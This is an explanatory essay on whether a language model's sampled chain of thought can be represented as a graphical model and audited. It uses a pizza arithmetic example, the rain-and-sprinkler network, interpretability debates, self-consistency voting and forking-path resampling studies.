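# Stochastic neural reasoning as a graphical model: can a model's inference steps be followed and audited?

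## How a language model reasons by sampling, and what a graphical model is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one piece at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. When a question needs several steps, current models write out their working before the answer, and anyone who relies on the answer has a reason to check that working. One proposal is to turn the working into a graph, with a node for each step or concept and an arrow wherever one depends on another. Computer scientists have had an exact theory of such graphs, the theory of graphical models, since the 1980s. Under that theory, a graph of a person's or machine's reasoning implies statements about probabilities that can be false.

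### Drawing one token after another

The pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The network first gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100. The drawn token is added to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for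 the next position from all the text so far, including its own earlier output. The loop ends when the model draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

Temperature controls how varied the draws are. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with the same four tokens, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, but falls to 0.27 at temperature 10, where the four tokens are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the top token every time, a method known as greedy decoding. Developers mostly avoid greedy decoding for large models because it produces generic and repetitive text. Plain sampling picks odd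 tokens often enough to spoil sentences, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them. Common remedies are a lower temperature and a cut-off that removes the least likely tokens before the draw.

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different text on different runs, even though it involves no sampling. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a busy server changes the order depending on which other users' requests it is handling at that moment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference swaps their ranking, and all the text after that word can change. The paper is a polemic in favour of randomness, but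 it usefully distinguishes variation that is there by design from variation that the hardware introduces by accident.

### Writing the steps down

One of the textbook's arithmetic problems will be our example from here on. Albert buys two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small pizzas of 8 slices each, and eats them all. How many slices does he eat? The written solution has three lines: 2 × 16 = 32 slices from the large pizzas, 2 × 8 = 16 from the small ones, and 32 + 16 = 48 in total.

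Those three lines are a chain of thought, the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, and each line is one step. A model could produce "48" straight after the question, but if it writes out the lines first, the 32 and the 16 are already in the text when the network has to produce the last sum. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) made the method popular. In its experiments, a few worked solutions were added to the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and the model then wrote similar solutions for new problems. With that change alone, a model with 540 billion parameters roughly matched systems that had extra training for the task on several sets of arithmetic word problems, and it set a record on one of them, GSM8K. Researchers had already tried letting models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mostly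 for problems about computer programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

Prompting of this kind is largely obsolete, because developers now train reasoning models to write such chains by default. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model attempts problems that have a clear right answer, an automatic check marks each response, and training adjusts the network to make correct responses more probable. This training does not guarantee that each line is sound, because a check that looks only at the final number would accept a solution with two mistakes that cancel out.

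A language model writes the lines of its reasoning by random sampling, as it does any other text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "2 × 16 =" the network gives "32" a probability of 0.9 and "22" a probability of 0.1. One run in ten will then contain 22, and the rest of the solution will probably build on it. The model might write 22 + 16 = 38, where the addition is correct but the answer to the problem is wrong. Halving the temperature squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the chance of a 22 to about one in eighty but does not eliminate it. Any chain of reasoning that a person reads is therefore one of many that the same model could have produced from the same question.

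### Graphical models

A graphical model is a graph whose nodes are random variables, quantities whose values are uncertain. In a directed graphical model, each edge is an arrow, and a node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. No path along the arrows may return to its starting node. The graph shows how to break up the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values. The joint probability is the product of each node's probability given its parents (Bishop, 2006, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, chapter *Graphical Models*).

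p(x₁, …, x_K) = ∏ₖ p(xₖ | parents of xₖ)

The graph is useful because of its missing edges, which represent conditional independences. Two variables a and b are conditionally independent given a third, c, if learning b tells you nothing more about a once you know c. This means p(a | b, c) = p(a | c), which Bishop requires to hold for every possible value of c. Where an edge is present, the variables may be dependent but don't have to be.

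A standard teaching example uses rain and a garden sprinkler. It rains with probability 0.3, and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.4, independently of the rain. The two can combine in four ways, and the ground is wet if either occurs. Arrows run from rain and from sprinkler to wet ground, but not between rain and sprinkler, so the joint distribution is p(rain) × p(sprinkler) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler).

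| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | wet |
| yes | off | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | wet |
| no | on | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | wet |
| no | off | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | dry |

The three wet cases add up to P(wet) = 0.58, so someone who sees wet ground should raise the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.30 / 0.58, or about 0.52. If that person then notices that the sprinkler is on, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of rain falls back to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3 because the sprinkler fully accounts for the wet ground.

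Rain and the sprinkler are independent until somebody looks at the ground, and dependent afterwards, because learning a common effect makes its causes dependent. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains this with a rule called d-separation, which gives every independence that follows from the shape of a graph. This kind of dependence can mislead someone who studies chains of thought. If they collect only the pizza solutions that end in 48, a mistake in the first line will go together with a mistake in the second, even if neither line influenced the other. This is because a 30 in the first line gives 48 only with an 18 in the second.

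### Seeing and doing

If someone instead wets the ground with a bucket, the ground is wet, as before, but the probability of rain stays at 0.3. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and observing what changes downstream. Ordinary probabilities do not distinguish an intervention from an observation. In Pearl's example, an arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can represent the same joint distribution, but clearing away the smoke does not put out the fire.

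Capturing the difference requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term. For the garden, let u₁ and u₂ be random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It rains if u₁ is below 0.3, the sprinkler is on if u₂ is below 0.4, and the ground is wet if it rains, the sprinkler is on, or both. In Pearl's method, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. Wetting the ground with the bucket therefore replaces the third equation with "the ground is wet". The equation for rain and the probability of rain stay the same. Only variables downstream of the change can be affected, such as whether the path is slippery. Because the noise terms are explicit, a structural causal model also defines counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened in a particular run if a variable had been different but the random draws had been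 the same.

### The graph a language model already has

A language model fits this framework without any effort. Write x₁, x₂, …, x_T for the tokens of a text, question and answer together. The probability of the whole text is

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

that is, the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on up to the last token given all the others. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this product as the definition of a language model. It has the form of Bishop's rule, a product over nodes of the probability of each node given its parents, with the parents of each token being all the tokens before it.

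The product is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every joint distribution and any ordering of the variables. Bishop's chapter calls the resulting graph fully connected, since every pair of nodes is linked, and points out that the absence of links is what carries information about a distribution. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, similarly observes that models that generate images pixel by pixel are directed graphical models that impose no independencies. The graph for a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 edges and no missing ones. (Tokens too far back for the network to take in would be an exception, but current models can take in hundreds of thousands.) The graph therefore shows only that each token the model produced in getting from the pizzas to 48 may have depended on any earlier token.

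Older language models did have missing edges. A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it, so its graph is a chain, and once the last word is known, the earlier text has no effect on the prediction. Such a model can't handle the pizza problem, where the final sum depends on a number from two lines back. Statisticians used to need missing edges to keep a model manageable. By the formulas in Bishop's chapter, a fully connected graph over 20 yes-or-no variables takes 1,048,575 numbers to specify, and a chain takes 39. Language models avoid this problem because a single network computes the probabilities at every position. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, recommends this arrangement over a separate network for each variable. Nothing in the construction of a language model favours a sparse graph. If its behaviour has a simpler structure, that structure must have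 come from training, and researchers have to find it.

The model is also a structural causal model, and its mechanism is unusually well known. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes each new token as a fixed function of all the earlier tokens and one random number between 0 and 1. In the four-token example, the probabilities laid end to end give "all" the stretch from 0 to 0.44, "the" the stretch from 0.44 to 0.77, and so on. If the random number is 0.5, the next token is "the". All the designed randomness comes from these numbers, and the rest is deterministic apart from the rounding effects described above. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, set up a similar model with a noise term for each token and treat editing a token as an intervention. In their example, a model has answered that its favorite color is blue,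 and one replaces "blue" with "purple" and lets the model continue from there.

A language model's text is easier to intervene on than most subjects of causal research. An economist cannot rerun a recession with one variable changed, but anybody with access to the model's text can replace the 32 with 22 and see what happens to the last line. The distinction between seeing and doing also applies. Finding 38 in the third line of a sampled solution is evidence of a mistake in the first line, whereas typing 38 there provides no evidence about the first line. The text that follows has the same distribution in both cases, provided that everything before the changed token stays the same, because each next token depends only on the text before it and a fresh random number.

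### Looking for a smaller graph

A true graph of the model's behaviour therefore already exists, but it is useless for checking the model's reasoning. Checking would require a smaller graph that is still true, if one exists.

A graphical model of the pizza problem might have four nodes: the question and the three lines of the solution. Fully connected, they have six edges. The arithmetic needs only five, because the count for the small pizzas does not depend on the count for the large ones. Removing the edge from the first line to the second assumes that, for the language model, p(second line | question, first line) = p(second line | question). One can test this by replacing the 32 with other numbers and sampling the second line many times for each. If "16" keeps the same probability throughout, the evidence favours leaving the edge out. If a mistake in the first line makes a mistake in the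 second more likely, the edge belongs in the graph, even though the arithmetic has no such dependence. A person who draws the graph by reading the solution would miss this edge.

The claim can also hold for one problem and fail for the next. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) derives causal structure among tokens from the last attention layer of a GPT model. Attention controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. The paper allows for differences between problems by assuming that each sequence has its own set of structural causal models, one for each attention unit in that layer. Extending a sequence with text of the kind the model was trained on should only add relations to the new tokens and leave those among the old ones unchanged. An auditor could read such a graph alongside a particular solution, but would need another for the next solution and could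 not assume that the two had much in common.

Researchers try to find or build smaller graphs in three ways. Some use the written chain of thought, where the nodes are steps and the edges run from each step to the later ones that depend on it. Others look inside the network, where the nodes are parts of the computation that may not appear in the text. Others design a system around a graph, so that the reasoning has to pass along edges that people can inspect.

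Finding a helpful graph inside the network is also hard, though finding some graph is easy. Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, note that a network of sigmoid units, which squash any number into the range from 0 to 1, already meets the definition of a directed graphical model. It has arrows and no cycles, and each unit's output can be read as the probability that a yes-or-no variable is "yes" given its parents. But the network does not calculate the probabilities that this graph implies, because it passes on each hidden unit's average value as if it were the actual value. Suppose a hidden unit is on half the time and feeds the next unit with a weight of 4. Averaging over the on and off cases gives the next unit a probability of about 0.74, while the network's shortcut gives 0.88. Li and colleagues do construct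 a graphical model that matches the network by repeatedly copying each hidden unit and everything that feeds into it, but the match becomes exact only as the number of copies goes to infinity. Their aim was to give the network a precise statistical meaning, which the construction does, and they say that nobody should actually build it. The copies make the calculation harder to follow, and what a node inside a network stands for is a separate question.

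An auditor would want a graph small enough to read, whose edges and missing edges both match what the model does when someone changes a step. The auditor could then trace the 48 back to the lines that produced it, but would still have to check separately whether those lines are right.

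## Whether a graph is easier to understand than a neural network

Since 1992, researchers have shown in several ways that a neural network is a graphical model, or very nearly one. Graphical models have a reputation for being easier to understand than neural networks, but if some graphs really are easier to read, the reason must be something other than their being graphs.

### Networks that are already graphs

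Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, designed a neural network that fits the definition exactly. "Belief network" is another name for a directed graphical model. The network's units are yes-or-no variables in a fixed order. Each unit adds up the weights on its connections from earlier units that are on, and the sigmoid function turns the total into the probability that the unit comes on. The unit is then set on or off at random according to that probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the units' states gives the probability of the complete pattern, as Bishop's rule requires. Visible units represent something in the data, such as a patient's symptoms, while hidden units capture patterns among the visible ones. Neal showed that such a network can approximate any distribution over k visible units arbitrarily closely, given 2ᵏ hidden units.

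The units of an ordinary neural network pass on fixed numbers instead of random draws, and Neal pointed out that this breaks the equivalence as soon as the network has hidden units. In *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, Shen and Cremers (2020) found a graph for ordinary networks in which each layer is a set of random variables that are conditionally independent of one another given the layers that feed into it. They proved that if each unit's response to its inputs is roughly a straight line, the network's usual calculation gives approximately the average values of these variables. The result covers many designs in practical use, but the approximation is good only where the weights are small or the response is already straight. For the hidden unit described earlier, which feeds the next unit with a weight of 4, the graph and the network give clearly different values,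 but with a weight of 0.4 both give 0.55.

Li and colleagues removed this error with their infinitely copied tree and proved that the match extends to training. As the number of copies grows, the adjustment that would best fit the tree to the data approaches the one that ordinary training makes to the network's weights. They call the tree easy to understand because a simple rule generates it from the network. With 100 copies at each stage, however, a unit three layers before the output appears at least a million times.

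Two recent papers do something similar for the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Both use belief propagation, an algorithm in which each node of a graph sends its neighbours messages about which values are likely and updates its own estimate from the messages it receives. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) proves that each layer of a transformer with sigmoid units carries out one round of belief propagation on a graph defined by the transformer's weights. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) uses an approximation to derive attention from another version of the algorithm. In that account, the layers infer both the graph's structure and the values of its variables.

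Representing a network as a graph doesn't explain why the network gave a particular answer. The theorem in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* holds for any weights, including random ones, so a transformer that has learned nothing has a graph too. The existence of the graph therefore can't explain what training achieved. The graph's nodes are also no easier to understand than the corresponding units in the network. Neal said that his units need not stand for anything meaningful to people, and he warned that the arrows need not run from cause to effect. In one of his designs for medical diagnosis, the arrows run from symptoms to diseases because that suits the task of predicting a disease, although diseases cause symptoms.

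### Taking the labels off

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that graphs are considered easy to understand because of their labels. His example is a version of the sprinkler graph in which the season affects the rain and the sprinkler, and a wet pavement becomes slippery.

Wentworth argues that a causal graph is no more interpretable than a neural network. The mathematics doesn't depend on the labels, so the same equations and code could equally well describe how room temperature and exercise affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects the next day's work. He takes interpretability to be matching the variables inside a model to things in the world, which is what researchers try to do when they look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. If the labels were deleted from a causal graph, someone would have to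 work out what each node stands for, and Wentworth sees no real difference between this task and the one with neurons. Putting the label "tree" back on a node doesn't help, since somebody would still have to check that the node tracks trees.

The three-node sprinkler graph is a fair test. Suppose rain is renamed QV7, the sprinkler MK2 and the wet ground ZT9, with the probabilities unchanged. Every calculation gives the same result as before. Seeing that ZT9 is on still makes QV7 more likely, and learning that MK2 is on still cancels the increase. A reader can follow these inferences and predict what will happen to ZT9 if someone switches the other two off, but can't tell that QV7 stands for rain, because the same graph could describe an alarm that either a burglar or a cat can set off.

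Wrong labels would be worse than none. If someone swaps the labels "rain" and "sprinkler", a reader who sees wet ground will calculate the probability of rain as 0.40 / 0.58 = 0.69, when it is 0.52.

In one experiment in Neal's paper, a computer learned the graph from data. Neal invented four diseases, each of which a patient had with 25% probability, and ten symptoms they could cause. He generated 200 imaginary patients and trained a network with five hidden units on their symptoms alone. Four of the units ended up with roughly the right connections to the symptoms, and the fifth went largely unused. The units had no names and came in no particular order, so Neal rearranged them by hand to line up with the diseases, which he could do because he had invented the diseases. When he dropped a rule that kept the weights from being negative, a unit sometimes came out reversed, so that "off" meant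 the patient was ill. A doctor who trained the same network on real patients would have had a good graphical model but no list of the true diseases to match its units against.

### Tracing a result and knowing what it means

One reader objected under Wentworth's post that its title claims too much, because a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000 that does the same job. The reader agreed with Wentworth about large systems, though, since nobody can read a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion. Another reader added that models stay small when people already understand the process well, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are too noisy to support anything more elaborate, but neither is true of general knowledge about the world.

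Some theory supports the expectation that learned graphs will be large. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, cites a proof by the computer scientist Shane Legg that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Even if a learning system starts as a short program, what it has learned will not be short. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, similarly argues that the opacity of large models has little to do with deep learning. However, Wyeth calls his essay intuitive speculation, and Legg's proof is about learners that can handle every sequence up to a given complexity, so it leaves open whether the part of a model that matters for one arithmetic problem could be small.

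Another reader pointed out that graphical models come with known procedures for drawing conclusions, so an inspector who trusts the procedure only has to examine the graph. In a neural network, the procedure and the knowledge it works on are mixed in the same weights. This reader thought that discovering a network was running a known inference algorithm on some enormous graph would be great progress, even if the graph itself stayed obscure, and that anyone who builds with graphs has this advantage from the start. Wentworth replied that the fair comparison is between the network and the graph themselves, which are both circuits in which each part interacts directly with only a few others.

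The theorem about sigmoid transformers weakens this objection. It provides the discovery the reader hoped for, but it applies even to random weights, so an inspector still has about as much work as before. The objection is stronger when designers choose the procedure and store the knowledge separately, as in the proposed Scientist AI, which would keep its theories about the world apart from the part that answers questions.

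Some readers thought that being able to trace a decision is valuable in itself. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can retrace the questions behind a given answer. Researchers have built such trees to imitate neural networks. Others thought that with a tree big enough to imitate GPT-3, a person could trace any single decision but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in a new situation. Prediction would be harder still if the tree worked through a problem in steps, using its own output as input each time.

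Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate traceability from grounding, as one reader proposed in slightly different words. A model is traceable if a person can follow a result back through the parts that produced it. It is grounded if the labels on its parts match what those parts represent. The sprinkler graph with random strings is traceable but not grounded. If a neuron in an otherwise unexplained network reliably responds to trees, that neuron is grounded, but it doesn't let anyone trace the network's decisions.

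People easily confuse traceability with grounding, as in an exchange about a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. One reader called the detector interpretable because anybody who reads the code can see that it will fail in autumn. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because the variable named "tree" does not track trees. Both were right, the reader about traceability and Wentworth about grounding.

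Tracing can be useful even without grounding. A programmer can recognise that a stretch of unlabelled code computes a Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing, and replace it with a well-tested routine. But an auditor also needs to judge whether a model's reasons are good. "The ground is wet because node 19,387 is at 0.7" may be a true account of how a model reached its answer, but it doesn't give an outsider enough information to make that judgement.

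The nodes of a hand-built graph have meanings from the start. The season can come from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on the valve. If the sensor breaks, an engineer knows where to look. People have built very large models like this, such as game engines and simulations of epidemics, and specialists can read their parts even though no single person understands a whole model. Wentworth replied that variables stop matching their names even in human-written programs, and that many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind. He also thought the comparison unfair, since nobody can write out by hand everything that a neural network learns. A graph that could match a network would have to be learned from data, and its nodes would start without names, like Neal's diseases.

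Wentworth is right about large learned models, including language models, but he overstates his case when the graph is small or hand-built. A graph of a model's written steps is a product of training, though every node has a label in plain English. For example, the first step of the pizza solution is labeled "32 slices from the large pizzas". The model wrote that label, so somebody still has to check whether it describes what the model used to reach 48.

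### Checking a translation

Wentworth gives no test for deciding when a model's variables match a person's concepts well enough. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* and compare it to the Turing test. In their view, a system is interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and predict what it will do.

Their example is Donald Duck with a thermostat and no manual. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a numeric display. With the wheel at 6, the display shows 1 and Donald is too hot. With the wheel at 4, it shows 2 and he is comfortable. Donald can now reason in two ways. He can stay with the machine's variables, going from "wheel at 4" to "display at 2", and then translate the result as "comfortable". Or he can translate first, reading "wheel at 4" as "medium heat", and work out for himself that medium heat is comfortable.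 He understands the thermostat if both routes always lead to the same place. Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance. Write m for the machine's calculation, h for the user's own reasoning and τ for the translation from the machine's variables to the user's. The requirement is then

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Interpretability in this sense is relative to a user, and it can be partial, since the two routes may agree for some wheel positions and not for others. Explaining a system through a simpler substitute makes the requirement stricter, because it must hold both between the system and the substitute and between the substitute and the user. For example, a reader may perfectly understand a graph drawn to explain a language model even though the graph doesn't match the model.

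Checking the requirement directly is feasible only for very small systems, because it must hold for every combination of inputs, and n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 image of black or white pixels, which has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible states. (The paper's claim that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe is wrong by about fifty powers of ten.) At a billion checks a second, checking every state would take about 40 trillion years.

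Missing edges reduce the work of checking a graph. If each variable is conditionally independent of the rest of the system given its direct neighbours (a Markov assumption), a user can check one step at a time without going back through the whole chain of reasoning. If each of 100 yes-or-no variables depends directly on at most three others, each needs a table of at most 8 rows, so the complete check covers at most 800 rows.

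The same idea can spare the user from looking at raw inputs. Suppose a picture shows a numeral and the question is whether the number is even. If a few concepts such as "one" and "red" contain all the information in the pixels that is relevant to the answer, the user can ignore the pixels and check only how the answer depends on the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a check shorter than the full table is possible exactly when such a smaller set of concepts exists and has a sound translation into the user's own concepts. A translation is sound if each concept applies to the same objects before and after translation, so "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

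These savings depend on the assumption being true. An auditor who assumes that the last line of the pizza solution depends only on the 32 and the 16 only has to check one addition. If the model took the 48 from somewhere else, the addition is still correct, but the auditor's explanation of how the model got 48 is wrong.

The Markov assumption also doesn't address grounding, which is whether a variable represents what its label says. Barbiero and colleagues describe a self-driving car in which a neural network estimates whether there is an ambulance or a green light ahead, and a simple weighted sum then determines whether the car brakes. Anyone can trace the sum, but whether the number labelled "ambulance" responds to ambulances depends on the neural network, and they say this needs a separate check.

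A system can also stay readable by presenting a different small piece each time. They imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, of which only one works on any given day, and a light shows which one. Donald then has to think about only one knob at a time, but what he learns about today's knob may not help him tomorrow. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their follow-up paper. If the rule changes with each input, nobody can predict what the system will do with a new one, so they suggest choosing the rules from a fixed set that people can check in advance. A graph drawn anew for each of a language model's answers has the same drawback, and there is no fixed set of rules to check.

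A translation can be wrong even if it gives the right answer every time. In one of their examples, a machine's concept labeled with the Latin word for "one" is on when the number is zero, and its concept labeled "zero" is on when the number is one, yet the machine and the user still agree that the number is even. They call this a reasoning shortcut. The sprinkler graph also allows one. The ground is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, so swapping those two labels leaves the prediction about the ground correct in all four cases. Someone who tested only those predictions would approve the graph, and might not notice the mistake until they turned off the sprinkler and saw the node marked "rain" switch off.

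To rule out such swaps, developers can fix the meaning of each concept during training, or look for the concepts afterwards with a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers. Both methods usually need labeled examples. These are easy to supply for rain, but much harder for the intermediate quantities in a language model's reasoning, where people may not know which concepts to look for.

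## One written chain among the many the model could have produced

A graph built from one written solution describes a single random sample. To explain why a model tends to answer 48 to the pizza question, an auditor also has to consider the other solutions the model could have written.

### The chain as a hidden variable

Let z stand for a complete chain of thought. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain that the model could write:

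p(answer | question) = Σ_z p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z)

Each term is the probability that the model writes a particular chain, multiplied by the probability that it gives the answer after that chain. The last line of a chain usually states an answer, so the second factor is mostly close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the uncertainty is about which chain the model will write.

In the pizza example, we can group the chains by their first line, which contains 32 in nine runs out of ten and 22 in the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model ends at 48 in 98% of runs after writing 32, and in 20% of runs after writing 22, because it sometimes corrects the mistake. The probability of 48 is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.90.

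*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of treating a chain of thought as a node in a graphical model. The basic graph has nodes for the question, the thought and the answer. Each node's value is a piece of text, and a language model supplies the conditional probabilities. A cascade is a program that samples several such variables in turn, and it may include loops, a calculator or a second model that checks the first. The thought is hidden in the statistical sense, even when the user can read it, because the probability of an answer given the question is a sum over all possible thoughts.

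The three-node graph has every possible edge, so it implies no conditional independence. A larger cascade can have missing edges, because the programmer decides what text each model call receives. If a call receives only "32 slices from the large pizzas", its output is conditionally independent of the original question given that text. Engineers can break this independence by accident. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes software that saves time by storing the network's internal encoding of each message and passing it to later calls. The encoding can carry information about earlier messages that the later call never received as text, so conditioning on the text alone no longer guarantees independence.

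### Voting over sampled chains

Dohan and colleagues point out that nobody can add up the terms for all possible strings. The usual shortcut at the time was to find one highly probable chain and ignore the rest. A few months earlier, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had proposed sampling many chains and choosing the most common final answer. The share of samples that end in 48 estimates p(48 | question) at the temperature used, so the majority vote picks the answer with the largest estimated sum.

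With 40 samples per question, voting raised the score of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the GSM8K word problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, explains that voting can work even if the model is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. It also claims that more samples always improve accuracy, but if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

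Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain's vote by its probability, and the GSM8K score fell to 59.9%. Sampling already favours probable chains, so this weighting counts their probability twice. It also favours short chains, because their probabilities are products of fewer factors below 1. When the researchers adjusted for length, the weights were almost equal and the score returned to 74.1%.

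An auditor can use a vote to measure how dependably the model reaches an answer, but the vote ignores the reasoning. A solution to the pizza problem that gets 48 by adding incorrect values of 30 and 18 counts as much as a correct solution, and the vote will be unanimous even if the model makes the same mistake in every chain.

In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep more of the information by plotting many chains at once. After each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. They convert these measurements into distances and draw the chains as clouds of points on a two-dimensional map. On 50 algebra questions, chains that ended in a wrong answer usually settled near it early, sometimes within the first 40% of their steps, while correct chains reached the right answer mostly in the last fifth. Such a map can show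 that a group of chains went wrong early, but it does not identify the step responsible.

### What a hundred rollouts can show

A chain of 50 steps with three alternatives at each step has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible versions. Writing them all out at a billion chains a second would take about 23 million years. Real chains have more steps and more alternatives.

Sampling makes it unnecessary to count every possible path, because its error depends on the number of samples, not the number of paths. In resampling, someone keeps a solution up to a chosen point and has the model finish it many times. Each completion is called a rollout. If 60 of 100 rollouts end with the answer 48, the estimated probability of that answer from that point is 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05.

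The effect of a single step is estimated by subtracting the rate before the step from the rate after it. Both rates are uncertain, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.07, and only effects larger than about 0.14 can be clearly distinguished from sampling noise. Detecting an effect of 0.01 with the same confidence would take about 19,000 rollouts on each side of the step. Long chains also produce false alarms, because a test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about seven of 144 comparisons in which nothing has changed.

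### Tokens where the answer forks

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for individual tokens that change the outcome. They began with one solution, the base path, written mostly by greedy decoding. At each token, they substituted every alternative with at least a 5% probability, up to ten, and sampled 30 rollouts from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, which gave an outcome distribution for each position, the probability of each final answer given the text so far. They then used a statistical test to look for change points, where the distribution shifts abruptly from one position to the next.

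Researchers tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks with 30 questions each, using about a million tokens per base path. One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and almost all continuations sampled from that point on ended in that wrong answer. Confidence in the answer rose from about 40% at the start of the solution to nearly 100% at the end. Someone who checked only the model's confidence in its last few words would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

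Some forks were in less obvious places. In one word problem about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. The share of base paths with at least one change point ranged from 0% in a simple coin-flipping task to 63% in a task that involved joining the last letters of names, and was 27% for GSM8K.

A base path can also pass many points where a different token would have greatly shifted the answers. The researchers estimated the chance of completing a solution without drawing any such token, and it averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. For coin flipping, where no base path had a change point, it was 20%. Small risks add up, so with a 2% chance of a major fork at each of 50 tokens, only 36% of runs would avoid them all.

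Forks can be defined in different ways. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, without resampling to check whether the answer changes. This takes much less computation than resampling, but the uncertainty may be between two tokens that lead to the same answer. On competition mathematics, the tokens at these points were mostly digits, variables and signs such as "=" and "−". On one set of problems, 83% of the points fell within or just after a key reasoning step.

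With only 30 rollouts per alternative, much of the movement between neighbouring positions is noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in two models with 8 billion parameters. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, at every sentence. For 100 multiple-choice questions, they collected 200 rollouts for each alternative, 1.77 billion tokens in all. The noise was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, as expected if random sampling were its only source. With 1,000 rollouts, available for two questions, the curves were smooth except for a few sharp forks. The newer data suggest that most individual tokens make little difference, whereas the 2024 study had called GPT-3.5's behaviour chaotic.

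If the true curve is nearly flat between forks, rollouts from neighbouring positions measure almost the same thing and can be pooled. *Forking Fast* first finds the change points and splits the solution into segments there. Within each segment, it averages the answer counts of neighbouring positions, giving more weight to closer ones. Ten positions with 30 rollouts each can together be almost as informative as 300 rollouts at one position, which would reduce the standard error from 0.09 to 0.03. In a test on every fourth token, 30 smoothed rollouts were as accurate as about 100 raw ones, and 5 were as accurate as 25. At 100 rollouts, smoothing did not improve accuracy.

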